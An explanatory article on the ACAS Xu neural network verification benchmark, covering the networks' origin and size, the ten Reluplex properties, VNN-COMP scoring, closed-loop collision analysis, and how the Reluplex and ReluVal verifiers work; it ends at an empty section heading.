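# The ACAS Xu benchmark and the limits of symbolic execution in neural network verification

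## What is ACAS Xu, and how large are its neural networks?

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) family, the planned successor to the equipment that large commercial aircraft carry today. In computer science, the name has come to mean 45 small neural networks that researchers trained to reproduce the system's decisions. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several claims about these networks in *Reluplex*, and developers of neural network verifiers have tested their tools on the same 45 ever since. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output meets some condition for every input in a given range.

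Specialised verifiers do well on this benchmark, provided they can treat the networks' arithmetic as exact arithmetic on real numbers. General-purpose methods have more difficulty. One of them is symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknowns instead of numbers and records the conditions under which the program takes each path. Although the networks are tiny, symbolic execution has serious difficulty with versions of them that use fixed-width integers when it runs inside a proof assistant, where a small trusted kernel checks every proof.

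### Two aircraft seen from above

The system models an encounter between two aircraft in two dimensions. The ownship is the drone it controls, and the intruder is the other aircraft. Five numbers describe the encounter and serve as the inputs to each network. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) took the ranges below from the networks' training data.

| Input | Meaning | Unit | Range |
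|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | feet | 0 to 60,760 |
| θ | direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the ownship's heading | radians | −π to π |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians | −π to π |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | feet per second | 100 to 1,200 |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | feet per second | 0 to 1,200 |

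The largest distance is about ten nautical miles, and beyond it the system does not direct the ownship to maneuver. Both angles are measured counter-clockwise, so a positive θ means the intruder is on the left.

There are five possible outputs, or advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that the ownship can keep its course. "Weak left" and "weak right" call for a turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" for a turn at 3 degrees per second, which takes the aircraft through a right angle in half a minute. A network does not output an advisory directly. It outputs five scores, one for each advisory, and the advisory with the lowest score wins. It helps to think of the scores as costs. (Some papers on the underlying table use the opposite sign and take the highest score, a trap for anyone who moves between the two.)

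Two other quantities determine which of the 45 networks to run, but are not inputs to any of them. The first is τ, the number of seconds until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The network inputs describe only horizontal geometry, so τ accounts for the vertical dimension. The second is the previous advisory, which keeps the system from switching back and forth between left and right.

MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* gives an example in which the intruder starts 43,736 feet away, directly to the left, on a course that will meet the ownship's in 100 seconds. The example uses the network for τ = 0 and a previous advisory of "clear of conflict". At first, "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, so it is the advisory chosen. As the distance shrinks, the choice changes to "weak right", then "strong right", and in the last moments "strong left". The example keeps the same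 network throughout, but in flight the system decides again every second, and the first "weak right" would switch it to a different network for the next decision.

### From a table of hundreds of gigabytes to 45 networks

The ACAS Xu networks compress a much larger lookup table. To build the table, the designers of ACAS X modelled collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads from one state to others with known probabilities and every outcome has a penalty or a reward. They solved the model with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the outcomes to the value of each action in each state. The table lists five scores for each state, one per action, and the system chooses the action with the best score.

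The ACAS Xu table originally took up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). The designers removed some entries where neighbouring values varied smoothly, which shrank the table by a factor of 180. The smaller table had 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, and took up a little over 2 GB. This was still too large for older hardware already certified for aircraft, which requires the data to fit in less than about 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

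Ordinary compression could not shrink the table enough without making its decisions worse. Decision trees, which split the states by one threshold after another, disagreed with the table on more than 6% of states even at 100 MB. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a single neural network on the whole table, with all seven quantities as inputs and about 600,000 adjustable numbers. They tried three to seven hidden layers and chose six, because a seventh improved the results little. The network took up 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size, and picked a different advisory from the table in about 2% of states.

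Running this network once took 50 times as long as looking up a value in the table. The system has to handle up to 30 intruders and uncertain sensor readings, which can require hundreds of runs in the one second between advisories. Julian and colleagues first tried deleting connections from the network, but deleting more than about 60% changed its decisions too much. They then replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and the table's nine values of τ (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds). Each network was trained only on its own slice of the table. Because the system runs only one small network per state, the time fell to slightly below that of a table lookup.

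The compression did not obviously make the system worse. Over 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with the final set of networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table, though the networks reversed the direction of turns somewhat more often. The networks may have performed well partly because they give a smooth function, whereas the table jumps from one grid point to the next.

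The small networks in that study had 45 units in each layer, while the ones that Katz and colleagues published, now the standard benchmark, have 50. This difference changes the count that follows.

### Counting the parameters

A neural network of this kind is a chain of simple steps. Its units stand in layers, and each unit holds one number. To compute a unit's number, multiply every number in the previous layer by a weight, add up the products and add one more constant, the bias. In the hidden layers, which lie between the inputs and the outputs, the unit then applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x) to the sum. If the sum is positive, it passes through unchanged and the unit is active. If the sum is negative, the unit outputs zero and is inactive. In matrix form, with hᵢ for the numbers in hidden layer i, Wᵢ for the weights and bᵢ for the biases, each hidden layer computes

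hᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ hᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

The last layer outputs its five sums as the scores, without applying the ReLU. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which are together called the network's parameters, until the scores are close to those in the table. After training, the parameters are constants.

Each ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs, 6 hidden layers of 50 units and 5 outputs, and every unit connects to every unit in the layer before it. The size follows directly:

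| Step | Weights | Biases | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs to the first hidden layer | 5 × 50 = 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Five steps from one hidden layer to the next | 5 × 2,500 = 12,500 | 5 × 50 = 250 | 5 × 2,550 = 12,750 |
| Last hidden layer to 5 scores | 50 × 5 = 250 | 5 | 255 |
| One network | 13,000 | 305 | 13,305 |

Each network has 300 ReLU units, in six layers of 50, and 13,305 parameters, of which 13,000 are weights. The 45 networks together have 598,725 parameters, almost exactly as many as the single network they replaced. At four bytes per number, they take up 2.4 MB, consistent with the "less than 3MB" that Katz and colleagues report. Sheikhi and Bak give 5 MB, which would fit eight-byte numbers. Language models with openly available weights now have up to about a trillion parameters, some 75 million times as many as one ACAS Xu network.

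Papers give different layer counts for the same networks because they count different things. Katz and colleagues write of 8 layers, including the input and output layers, in their introduction and of 6 hidden layers later on. The software package pycasx, which reads the network files, counts the 7 weight matrices, one for each step between neighbouring layers.

The files also come in two versions. One accepts inputs in feet and radians. For the other, from the repository of the yearly verification competition, the user must first subtract a mean from each input and divide by a range. For the distance ρ, MathWorks lists a mean of 19,791.091 and a range of 60,261, so 0 to 60,760 feet becomes −0.3284 to 0.6799. The output scores need a similar conversion. The networks compute the same thing in both versions, but a condition on the distance uses different numbers in each.

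A computer can easily run a network once, which takes 13,000 multiplications, about as many additions and 300 comparisons with zero. Determining what the network does on all possible inputs is harder.

### What it means to verify a network

A property is a claim of the form "for every input in this region, the output meets this condition". A typical ACAS Xu property is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. Katz and colleagues wrote ten such properties, and most later work uses some of them.

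Testing cannot prove a property like this. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, point out that simulations cover only a finite number of encounters, while a network is a complicated continuous function whose outputs are hard to predict between them. A grid with 100 values for each of the five inputs has ten billion points, and testing them all would still leave the gaps between them unchecked. With the original table, one could at least list all the entries.

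One input is enough to disprove a property if it lies in the region and its output breaks the condition. Anyone can check such a counterexample by running the network once. Proofs are harder to find because they must rule out every counterexample.

A toy network illustrates the remaining terms. It has one input x, two hidden units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and one output that adds them, so the output is always the absolute value of x. The property that the output is at most 1 for every x in the region from −1 to 1 is true. If the region is extended to run from −1 to 2, the property becomes false, and x = 1.5 is a counterexample.

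Suppose a simple verifier bounds each hidden unit separately. For x between −1 and 1, it calculates that neither unit exceeds 1, so the output never exceeds 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. Because the property is true, there is no counterexample to find either, and the verifier stops without an answer. The bound is loose because it ignores the fact that the two units are never active at the same time. A better verifier would treat x ≥ 0 and x < 0 as separate cases and complete the proof using the fact that one unit is zero in each.

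Both verifiers are sound, meaning they never report a false property as proved. Only the second is also complete, meaning that, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Safety depends on soundness, but soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that returns "don't know" for every property is sound. Completeness makes a verifier useful on hard questions, but it sets no limit on how long verification takes, and a complete verifier can easily run for days without producing an answer. Both guarantees are also easier to establish for a method than for the program that implements it. Katz and colleagues prove that their method is sound and complete, but acknowledge that their program cannot guarantee soundness because it uses rounded floating-point arithmetic for speed.

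### Prototypes, not avionics

Katz and colleagues describe the 45 networks as an early prototype, so results on this benchmark should not be read as results about equipment that flies. Two years later, Julian and Kochenderfer still described the decision logic of the ACAS X family as a numeric table, and neural networks as a suggested way to compress it. *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for the verification tool CAISAR, also distinguishes the ACAS Xu specification from the networks that implement part of it. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, by Irfan, Julian and colleagues, deals with a separate set of networks in the same family, for small drones.

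Proving every benchmark property would not make the prototype safe to fly. Each property concerns one run of one network, while a collision results from a series of decisions and how the aircraft responds to them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses this full sequence of decisions and responses. It assumes perfect sensors, a drone that obeys every advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Even under these generous assumptions, it finds encounters in which the original networks steer the drone to within 500 feet of an intruder at the same altitude, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

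## What does the benchmark ask a verifier to prove?

Each of the ten properties from Katz and colleagues specifies a range for each of the five inputs and a condition on the five scores. Some require that a network not advise unnecessary turns. Others require its advice to stay the same throughout a region, or rule out strong turns while the aircraft are far from losing vertical separation. Each property comes with a list of the networks it applies to, because the right advice also depends on the previous advisory and on τ.

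Two indices identify each network. The first is the position of the previous advisory in this list: clear of conflict (COC in the table), weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right. The second is the position of τ among its nine values. N₁,₁ is therefore the network for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and τ = 0, and N₃,₃ is the one for "weak right" and τ = 5 seconds.

| | Encounter | Required output | Networks | Verdict in 2017 |
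|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower than the ownship | COC score at most 1,500 | all 45 | holds on 41, undecided on 4 |
| 2 | Same as 1 | COC score not the highest | the 36 with a previous advisory other than COC | holds on 1, false on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder close, straight ahead, flying towards the ownship | COC score not the lowest | all but N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉ | holds on all 42 |
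| 4 | Intruder close, straight ahead, flying the same way but slower | COC score not the lowest | the same 42 | holds on all 42 |
| 5 | Intruder very close, ahead to the left, oncoming | strong right lowest | N₁,₁ | holds |
| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 feet away and well to one side | COC lowest | N₁,₁ | holds |
| 7 | Any encounter in the training range | neither strong turn lowest | N₁,₉ | undecided |
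| 8 | Intruder behind to the right, on nearly the same heading, both fast | COC or weak left lowest | N₂,₉ | false |
| 9 | Intruder near, ahead to the right, oncoming, both slow | strong left lowest | N₃,₃ | holds |
| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 feet away to the left, both fast | COC lowest | N₄,₅ | holds |

That makes 171 pairs of a property and a network. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' program, proved the property for 130 of them, found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on 5.

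When a property fails, the fault may lie in the property or in the network. Property 2 failed on almost every network because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the property was at fault. The counterexample to Property 8 revealed a fault in the network, whose output for that input differs from the lookup table it should reproduce. Simulations had already shown such a discrepancy. Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network, but the benchmark still uses the old one.

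The short descriptions also make the properties sound more general than their numerical bounds allow. Property 6 is described as covering an intruder that is "sufficiently far away", but the intruder's heading must be within 0.3 degrees of the exact opposite of the ownship's, on one side only. Properties 5, 9 and 10 allow similarly narrow ranges of headings. (Property 6 also allows distances up to 62,000 feet, slightly beyond the range on which the networks were trained.) Property 7 is the only one that covers the full range of every input, and it is one of the two that Reluplex could not finish.

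### Properties 1 and 3 in numbers

For the network files with scaled inputs, a property's ranges must be scaled the same way as the inputs. The distance becomes (ρ − 19,791.091) / 60,261, both angles are divided by 2π, and the speeds become (v_own − 650) / 1,100 and (v_int − 600) / 1,200. The table shows the regions for properties 1 and 3 before and after scaling. The scaled bounds are rounded from those in the CAISAR tutorial. Where Katz and colleagues set no limit, the limit of the training range applies.

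| Input | Property 1 | Scaled | Property 3 | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ (feet) | 55,947.691 to 60,760 | 0.6 to 0.6799 | 1,500 to 1,800 | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
| θ (radians) | −π to π | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| ψ (radians) | −π to π | −0.5 to 0.5 | 3.10 to π | 0.4934 to 0.5 |
| v_own (feet per second) | 1,145 to 1,200 | 0.45 to 0.5 | 980 to 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| v_int (feet per second) | 0 to 60 | −0.5 to −0.45 | 960 to 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

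The figure of 55,947.691 feet is exactly 0.6 in scaled units, which suggests that someone chose the region in those units and converted it back. Property 1's region leaves both angles free and covers about one part in 5,000 of the full training range, while Property 3's covers about one part in 40 million.

The output threshold in property 1 also needs scaling, from 1,500 to 3.9911. The output condition in property 3 needs no conversion because it only compares the five scores with one another, and scaling shifts and stretches them all in the same way, which leaves their order unchanged.

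A solver does not check these statements directly. It looks for a counterexample, which means that someone has to negate the property first. Write x for the five scaled inputs and y₀ to y₄ for the five scores that the network computes from x, with y₀ for "clear of conflict". Property 1 requires y₀ ≤ 3.9911 for every x in its region. The negated version asks for a single x in the region with

y₀ > 3.9911.

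Property 3 requires "clear of conflict" to lose to at least one other advisory, so it is a chain of alternatives: y₀ > y₁, or y₀ > y₂, or y₀ > y₃, or y₀ > y₄. Negation turns the "or" into "and". The solver has to find an x in the region with

y₀ ≤ y₁ and y₀ ≤ y₂ and y₀ ≤ y₃ and y₀ ≤ y₄.

This form is convenient because every condition must hold at once, so the solver can treat them as one list of linear inequalities. If some x satisfies the list, the answer is "sat" (satisfiable) and the property is false. If the solver shows that no x does, the answer is "unsat" and the property is proved. Readers new to the field can easily confuse the two answers because "unsat" sounds like a failure.

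If "clear of conflict" ties with another advisory for the lowest score, the negated condition above counts the input as a counterexample. The CAISAR tutorial's specification file does the same, but the formula in its explanatory text writes the original property with ≥ instead of >, so a tie would satisfy it. The difference rarely matters with real-valued scores. Fixed-width integer scores tie more often because they can take far fewer values, so a specification for quantised networks has to define whether a tie violates the property.

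Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, which is not one of the ten claims. A network is locally robust at a point if it gives the same advisory for every input within some distance δ of that point in each coordinate. They tested five points on one network. The network was robust at three of them at the largest distance tried, 0.1, and stopped being robust at the other two somewhere between 0.025 and 0.05. Global robustness applies a similar condition to all inputs at once and requires the solver to reason about two copies of the network side by side. They could prove it only for networks much smaller than the ACAS Xu networks.

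### The yearly competition

ACAS Xu is one of the benchmarks in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has taken place every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest edition, which 13 tools entered.

Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The network is stored in ONNX, a common exchange format for neural networks, and the property in VNN-LIB, a text format that began as a subset of the language used by general-purpose logic solvers. The VNN-LIB file gives the conditions a counterexample must meet, so the verifier doesn't have to negate the property itself.

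The ACAS Xu set has 45 networks, 10 properties and 186 instances, 15 more than the pairs that Katz and colleagues tested. The total of 186 fits if the first four properties run on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. In that case, the extra 15 are pairs that Katz and colleagues deliberately left out, such as property 3 on the three networks where the previous advisory is "clear of conflict" and τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, is 60 seconds or more. A counterexample on one of those pairs would not contradict their 2017 results. With that much time left, "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice.

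Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance. The limits for ACAS Xu add up to six hours, or 116 seconds per instance on average, whereas Reluplex's proofs of property 1 took more than two and a half hours per network. The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and each team chooses between a machine with many processor cores and one with a graphics card.

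A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, and nothing if it runs out of time or gives no answer. It loses 150 points for an incorrect answer. Finishing early earns no bonus. The organisers then rescale the totals so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives ACAS Xu the same weight as every other benchmark, regardless of the number of instances.

The right answer to some instances is not known beforehand. When tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the one that reports a counterexample, because the organisers can check it by running the network. However, most verifiers use real arithmetic while the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, and the two can give different answers close to the boundary. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance on all the conditions, but this enlarged the region of accepted counterexamples. One tool could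 correctly prove the original property while another "disproved" it with a point just outside the original region.

Ladner and colleagues report a stricter rule for 2026. The counterexample's input must lie exactly within the region. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of the standard software, and if the scores meet the counterexample's conditions exactly, the property counts as false. If the scores miss those conditions by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers cannot use its answer to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. They acknowledge this is a compromise, since their own run is also a finite-precision calculation.

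The competition has no comparable check for proofs. A tool that returns "unsat" keeps its points unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant for ACAS Xu, samples the network and searches for its extreme outputs, then reports a property as proved if those outputs stay within bounds. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". A good competition score is therefore evidence that a tool is reliable, but weaker evidence than a proof that someone else can check.

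The 2026 edition also introduced a new version of VNN-LIB, which can express properties about several networks or several runs of one network. Two new ACAS Xu sets, "isomorphic" and "monotonic", have 50 instances each and are available only in this version. The competition now includes claims that involve more than one copy of a network, which verifiers could not handle for networks of this size in 2017.

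### From one decision to a whole encounter

A verifier that proves property 3 for all 42 networks has checked them only in situations where the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. The aircraft will pass each other in less than a second. Even a strong turn would move the ownship sideways by only about 20 feet in that time, far too little to keep the aircraft 500 feet apart. If τ is 0, no advisory can prevent a near mid-air collision at this point. The property is still a useful test, since a network that reported "clear of conflict" here would have learned something badly wrong. But it does not cover the much earlier decisions that could have prevented this.

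Property 1 has a different limitation. It caps the score for "clear of conflict" but does not require that score to be the lowest, so a network can satisfy it and still advise a turn.

All ten properties are open-loop, meaning they concern a single run of a network. A closed-loop analysis follows the repeated cycle of advisory, turn and new inputs. Bak and Tran set out to prove that this cycle never leads to a near mid-air collision at any speed or direction in the operating range.

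The researchers assumed that sensors are perfect, that the ownship follows advisories immediately and keeps a constant speed, and that the intruder flies straight. If the networks fail under these conditions, sensor noise, delays and unexpected turns cannot be the cause.

The method works backwards from the collision:

1. Take every situation in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and τ is 0, and divide these situations into small cells by position, speed and heading. The first attempt used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 cells, including the choice of previous advisory and whether the aircraft were already at the same altitude.
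2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. The turn rate is constant during that second, so the calculation is linear and exact.
3. Round those earlier states to the grid and run the networks on them. Keep only the states in which a network would really have given the advisory that leads to the cell.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none are left, the cell is unreachable and therefore safe. If the trail leads back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where every encounter begins, there is a path from a normal start to a collision.

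The rounding makes step 3 possible because the program can run the networks on a finite list of states instead of analysing their layers. It applies only to the aircraft's state and leaves the networks' weights and arithmetic unchanged, unlike in a quantised network. Because each path found in step 4 belongs to a slightly altered system, Bak and Tran replayed it on the original networks without rounding. If the collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and tried again. They prove that this process eventually ends, either with a proof for the rounded system or with a collision in the original one.

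Finding a collision in the original system usually took less than a minute. In one, the intruder flies at 1,113 feet per second and the ownship at 140. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, and less than a minute later the two aircraft are 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve this. A second case is more worrying because there would have been no near miss without the system. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the ownship, flying at 114, has already left the intruder's path. The system orders a right turn anyway and keeps the ownship turning until it is back in front of the intruder, and the two come within 254 feet.

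Another case has a much slower intruder, at 390 feet per second, and lasts 159 seconds. Shortly before the end, the intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship, so the network's input θ jumps from −π to π, the opposite end of its range. The physical situation has barely changed, but the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right". Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the collision. None of the ten properties would have caught the fault, because each concerns a single run of the network and the fault appears only when two runs are compared.

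Random simulation also finds such cases, but rarely the extreme ones. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters at equal altitude under the same assumptions and found about 17 near mid-air collisions per 1.5 million. In all of them, the intruder flew faster than 927 feet per second, so from simulation alone, slower intruders would have seemed safe. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, only about one encounter in 21 million led to a near mid-air collision.

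Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for only part of the speed range, when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. It applies to a drone that rounds its sensor readings in the same way, but not to the original networks. It also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. This limitation does not affect the collisions Bak and Tran found, and they note that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

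The evidence is weaker just below that speed range. Their counterexample has an ownship at 964 feet per second and ends with the aircraft 498.5 feet apart, 1.5 feet inside the limit. The trace also switches between networks as if the sixth value of τ were 50 seconds, but Katz and colleagues give 40. With the original values, some decisions would come from other networks and the encounter might end differently. The slow-ownship collisions at equal altitude use only the networks for τ = 0, so this discrepancy does not affect them.

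The result is consistent with Julian and colleagues' finding that the networks and the lookup table had nearly equal collision rates, because those rates are averages over simulated encounters. A system can have a low average collision rate and still cause particular collisions that would not have happened without it. Bak and Tran analyse only the networks, so their result does not show whether the table would have steered the drone into the same encounters.

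The more recent *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results from a friendly competition between closed-loop analysis tools on VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that climbs and descends instead of turning. VerticalCAS has nine networks, each with 3 inputs and 100 hidden units. The task is much narrower than Bak and Tran's. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below a descending ownship, and the tool must show that the two stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds.

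The tool CORA settled each case in about a fifth of a second or less. When the pilot always responded with the middle of the permitted accelerations, it proved the two slower descents safe and found violations for the two faster ones. With the least favourable response, it proved only the slowest descent, 19.5 feet per second, safe. These violations are not collisions, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally. The violation at the fastest descent, 28.5 feet per second, doesn't count against the networks, because the ownship loses another 37 feet and comes inside the 100-foot limit even if the pilot pulls up as hard as any advisory allows.

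## How do specialised verifiers solve the benchmark?

The ReLU is the only nonlinear step in an ACAS Xu network. If the same units were active for every input in a property's region, a verifier could replace each active unit with its weighted sum and each inactive unit with zero. The network would reduce to five linear formulas in five inputs, and checking the property would mean solving a linear program, which is a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Computers solve linear programs of this size almost instantly.

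Most regions are harder, because some units are active in one part of the region and inactive in another. With 300 units, there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) conceivable combinations of active and inactive units. The problem is NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Specialised verifiers succeed on ACAS Xu because they rule out nearly all of these combinations without examining them one by one.

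The earlier toy network computed the absolute value of one input. Feeding it the difference of two inputs gives a slightly richer example:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), with a and b between 0 and 1.

Here p is a − b and q is b − a. Plain interval arithmetic tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity, so it again gives y ≤ 2, although the output never exceeds 1.

Splitting on the first unit closes the gap, as before. If p ≥ 0, then q = −p ≤ 0, so y = a − b ≤ 1. The case p ≤ 0 is symmetric. Two cases are enough here, although two units could require four, because fixing the first unit also fixes the second.

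### Reluplex: repair first, split late

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their permitted ranges. The algorithm moves an out-of-range variable back into range and adjusts others to keep the equations true. It stops when every value is in range, or when a variable is out of range and no other variable can change within its own range to correct it, which proves that there is no solution.

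Katz and colleagues gave each ReLU unit two variables, one for its input sum and one for its output. Reluplex allows their values to violate the ReLU function temporarily, just as simplex allows variables to go out of bounds, and corrects them later.

Suppose the query on the toy network is to find an input with y ≥ 0.5, and all values start at zero. Reluplex raises y to 0.5. The first unit's output must then also rise to 0.5, so it no longer matches its sum, p = 0. Reluplex raises p to 0.5, which requires raising a to 0.5 to satisfy p = a − b. Now q is −0.5, the second unit's output is zero as it should be, and the search ends with a = 0.5 and b = 0, without having to fix in advance which units are active.

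For y ≥ 1.1, no sequence of repairs can succeed. After repairing the same unit five times, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases. It first assumes that the unit is active, then that it is inactive. Both cases fail, so no such input exists.

Tighter bounds can make this split unnecessary. Neither unit can output more than 1, so to reach 1.1 each must output at least 0.1. Both units would then be active, with p and q positive, which is impossible because q = −p. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, the bounds fixed all the others. When a contradiction appears, Reluplex identifies the earlier split that caused it and can undo several splits at once.

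The 2017 results show how much work remained:

| Property | Networks settled | Total time | Average per network | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 of 45 | 110 hours | 2.7 hours | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | 36 of 36 | 23 hours | 38 minutes | 372,903 |
| 3 | 42 of 42 | 7.8 hours | 11 minutes | 52,080 |
| 4 | 42 of 42 | 3.5 hours | 5 minutes | 23,940 |
| 5 | 1 of 1 | 5.4 hours | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| 6 | 1 of 1 | 50 hours | 50 hours | 548,496 |
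| 7 | 0 of 1 | ran out of time | – | – |
| 8 | 1 of 1 | 11 hours | 11 hours | 116,697 |
| 9 | 1 of 1 | 28 hours | 28 hours | 227,002 |
| 10 | 1 of 1 | 5.5 hours | 5.5 hours | 88,520 |

The settled pairs took about ten days of computing in total and about three million splits, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰. The running time depends heavily on the size of the region. In one of the local robustness tests, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advisory stays the same within a distance of 0.01 in each coordinate, and over four hours for a distance of 0.1.

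Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers. Four were SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which look for solutions to logical formulas that can include arithmetic. The fifth, Gurobi, is a commercial solver for linear programs and related problems. Each solver received eight simple queries about two of the networks, with four hours per query. For each query, the solver had to find an input for which one score is at least a given constant, and such an input always existed.

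| Solver | Queries solved | Time for each solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 of 8 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

The SMT solvers had no built-in support for ReLUs, so they had to treat each one as an "or" between two cases. They also calculated with exact fractions, which Katz and colleagues estimate to be at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic. Gurobi's logs showed that it was fast when it could avoid splitting into cases and otherwise ran out of time.

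This comparison is out of date, since all of these solvers have had years of further development. It was narrow even in 2017 because it used only queries that had solutions, and therefore did not test how well the general solvers prove properties. Part of Reluplex's advantage also came from not using exact arithmetic.

That sacrifice let some wrong answers through, even though Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex's counterexamples to property 2 on N₄,₂ and N₅,₃ came from rounding errors and that neither network has a real one. The 2017 count of 35 networks that violate property 2 is therefore probably slightly too high.

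### ReluVal: split the inputs

Wang and colleagues' tool ReluVal uses improved interval arithmetic instead of a solver. When the resulting bounds are too loose, it cuts the input region into smaller boxes.

ReluVal improves on plain interval arithmetic by carrying formulas through the network for as long as possible. Suppose x is between 0 and 1, one unit computes 2x, another computes −x, and the next layer adds them. Plain interval arithmetic gives the sum a range from −1 to 2. ReluVal adds the formulas to get x, which gives the correct range from 0 to 1.

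At each ReLU, ReluVal checks the range of the incoming sum. If the sum is never negative, the formula passes through unchanged, and if it is never positive, the output is zero. If it can be either, ReluVal loses some information because it sets the lower bound to zero and usually replaces the upper formula with a single number, its largest value.

In the toy network, both units are of this last kind. ReluVal loses both formulas and arrives at y ≤ 2, no better than plain intervals. It then has to split the inputs. Cutting the ranges of a and b in half gives four boxes:

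| | b from 0 to 0.5 | b from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a from 0 to 0.5 | each unit at most 0.5, so y ≤ 1 | only the second unit active, so y = b − a ≤ 1 |
| a from 0.5 to 1 | only the first unit active, so y = a − b ≤ 1 | each unit at most 0.5, so y ≤ 1 |

All four boxes satisfy the property, which completes the proof. In two of them, the smaller ranges fix the state of both units. In the other two, neither unit is fixed, but the bounds are now tight enough to prove the property.

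On a real network, ReluVal halves the range of one input at a time. It estimates how strongly each input affects the output, multiplies this by the width of the input's range, and picks the input with the largest product. If the output can only rise or only fall as an input increases, ReluVal checks only the two ends of that input's range. It also runs the network at the midpoint of each undecided box, in case that point is a counterexample. Unlike Reluplex, it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so rounding errors cannot produce a false proof.

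Wang and colleagues found that carrying formulas reduced the average number of successive cuts by up to 49% and the running time by 99.99%. Running time can plausibly fall by so much more than the number of cuts because each further round of cuts can double the number of boxes.

Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal was 200 times as fast as Reluplex on average, but the speedup varied widely between properties. The time for property 6 fell from 61 hours to 47 seconds, and for property 10 from more than 6 hours to 11 seconds. On property 2, the two tools took almost the same time, at 34 and 33 hours for 34 networks. ReluVal was about six times as fast in total time over all ten properties, counting Reluplex's unfinished runs only up to the point where they stopped. ReluVal also ran on many processor cores at once, which is easy when the boxes are independent but hard for a solver like Reluplex.

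### Why five inputs help

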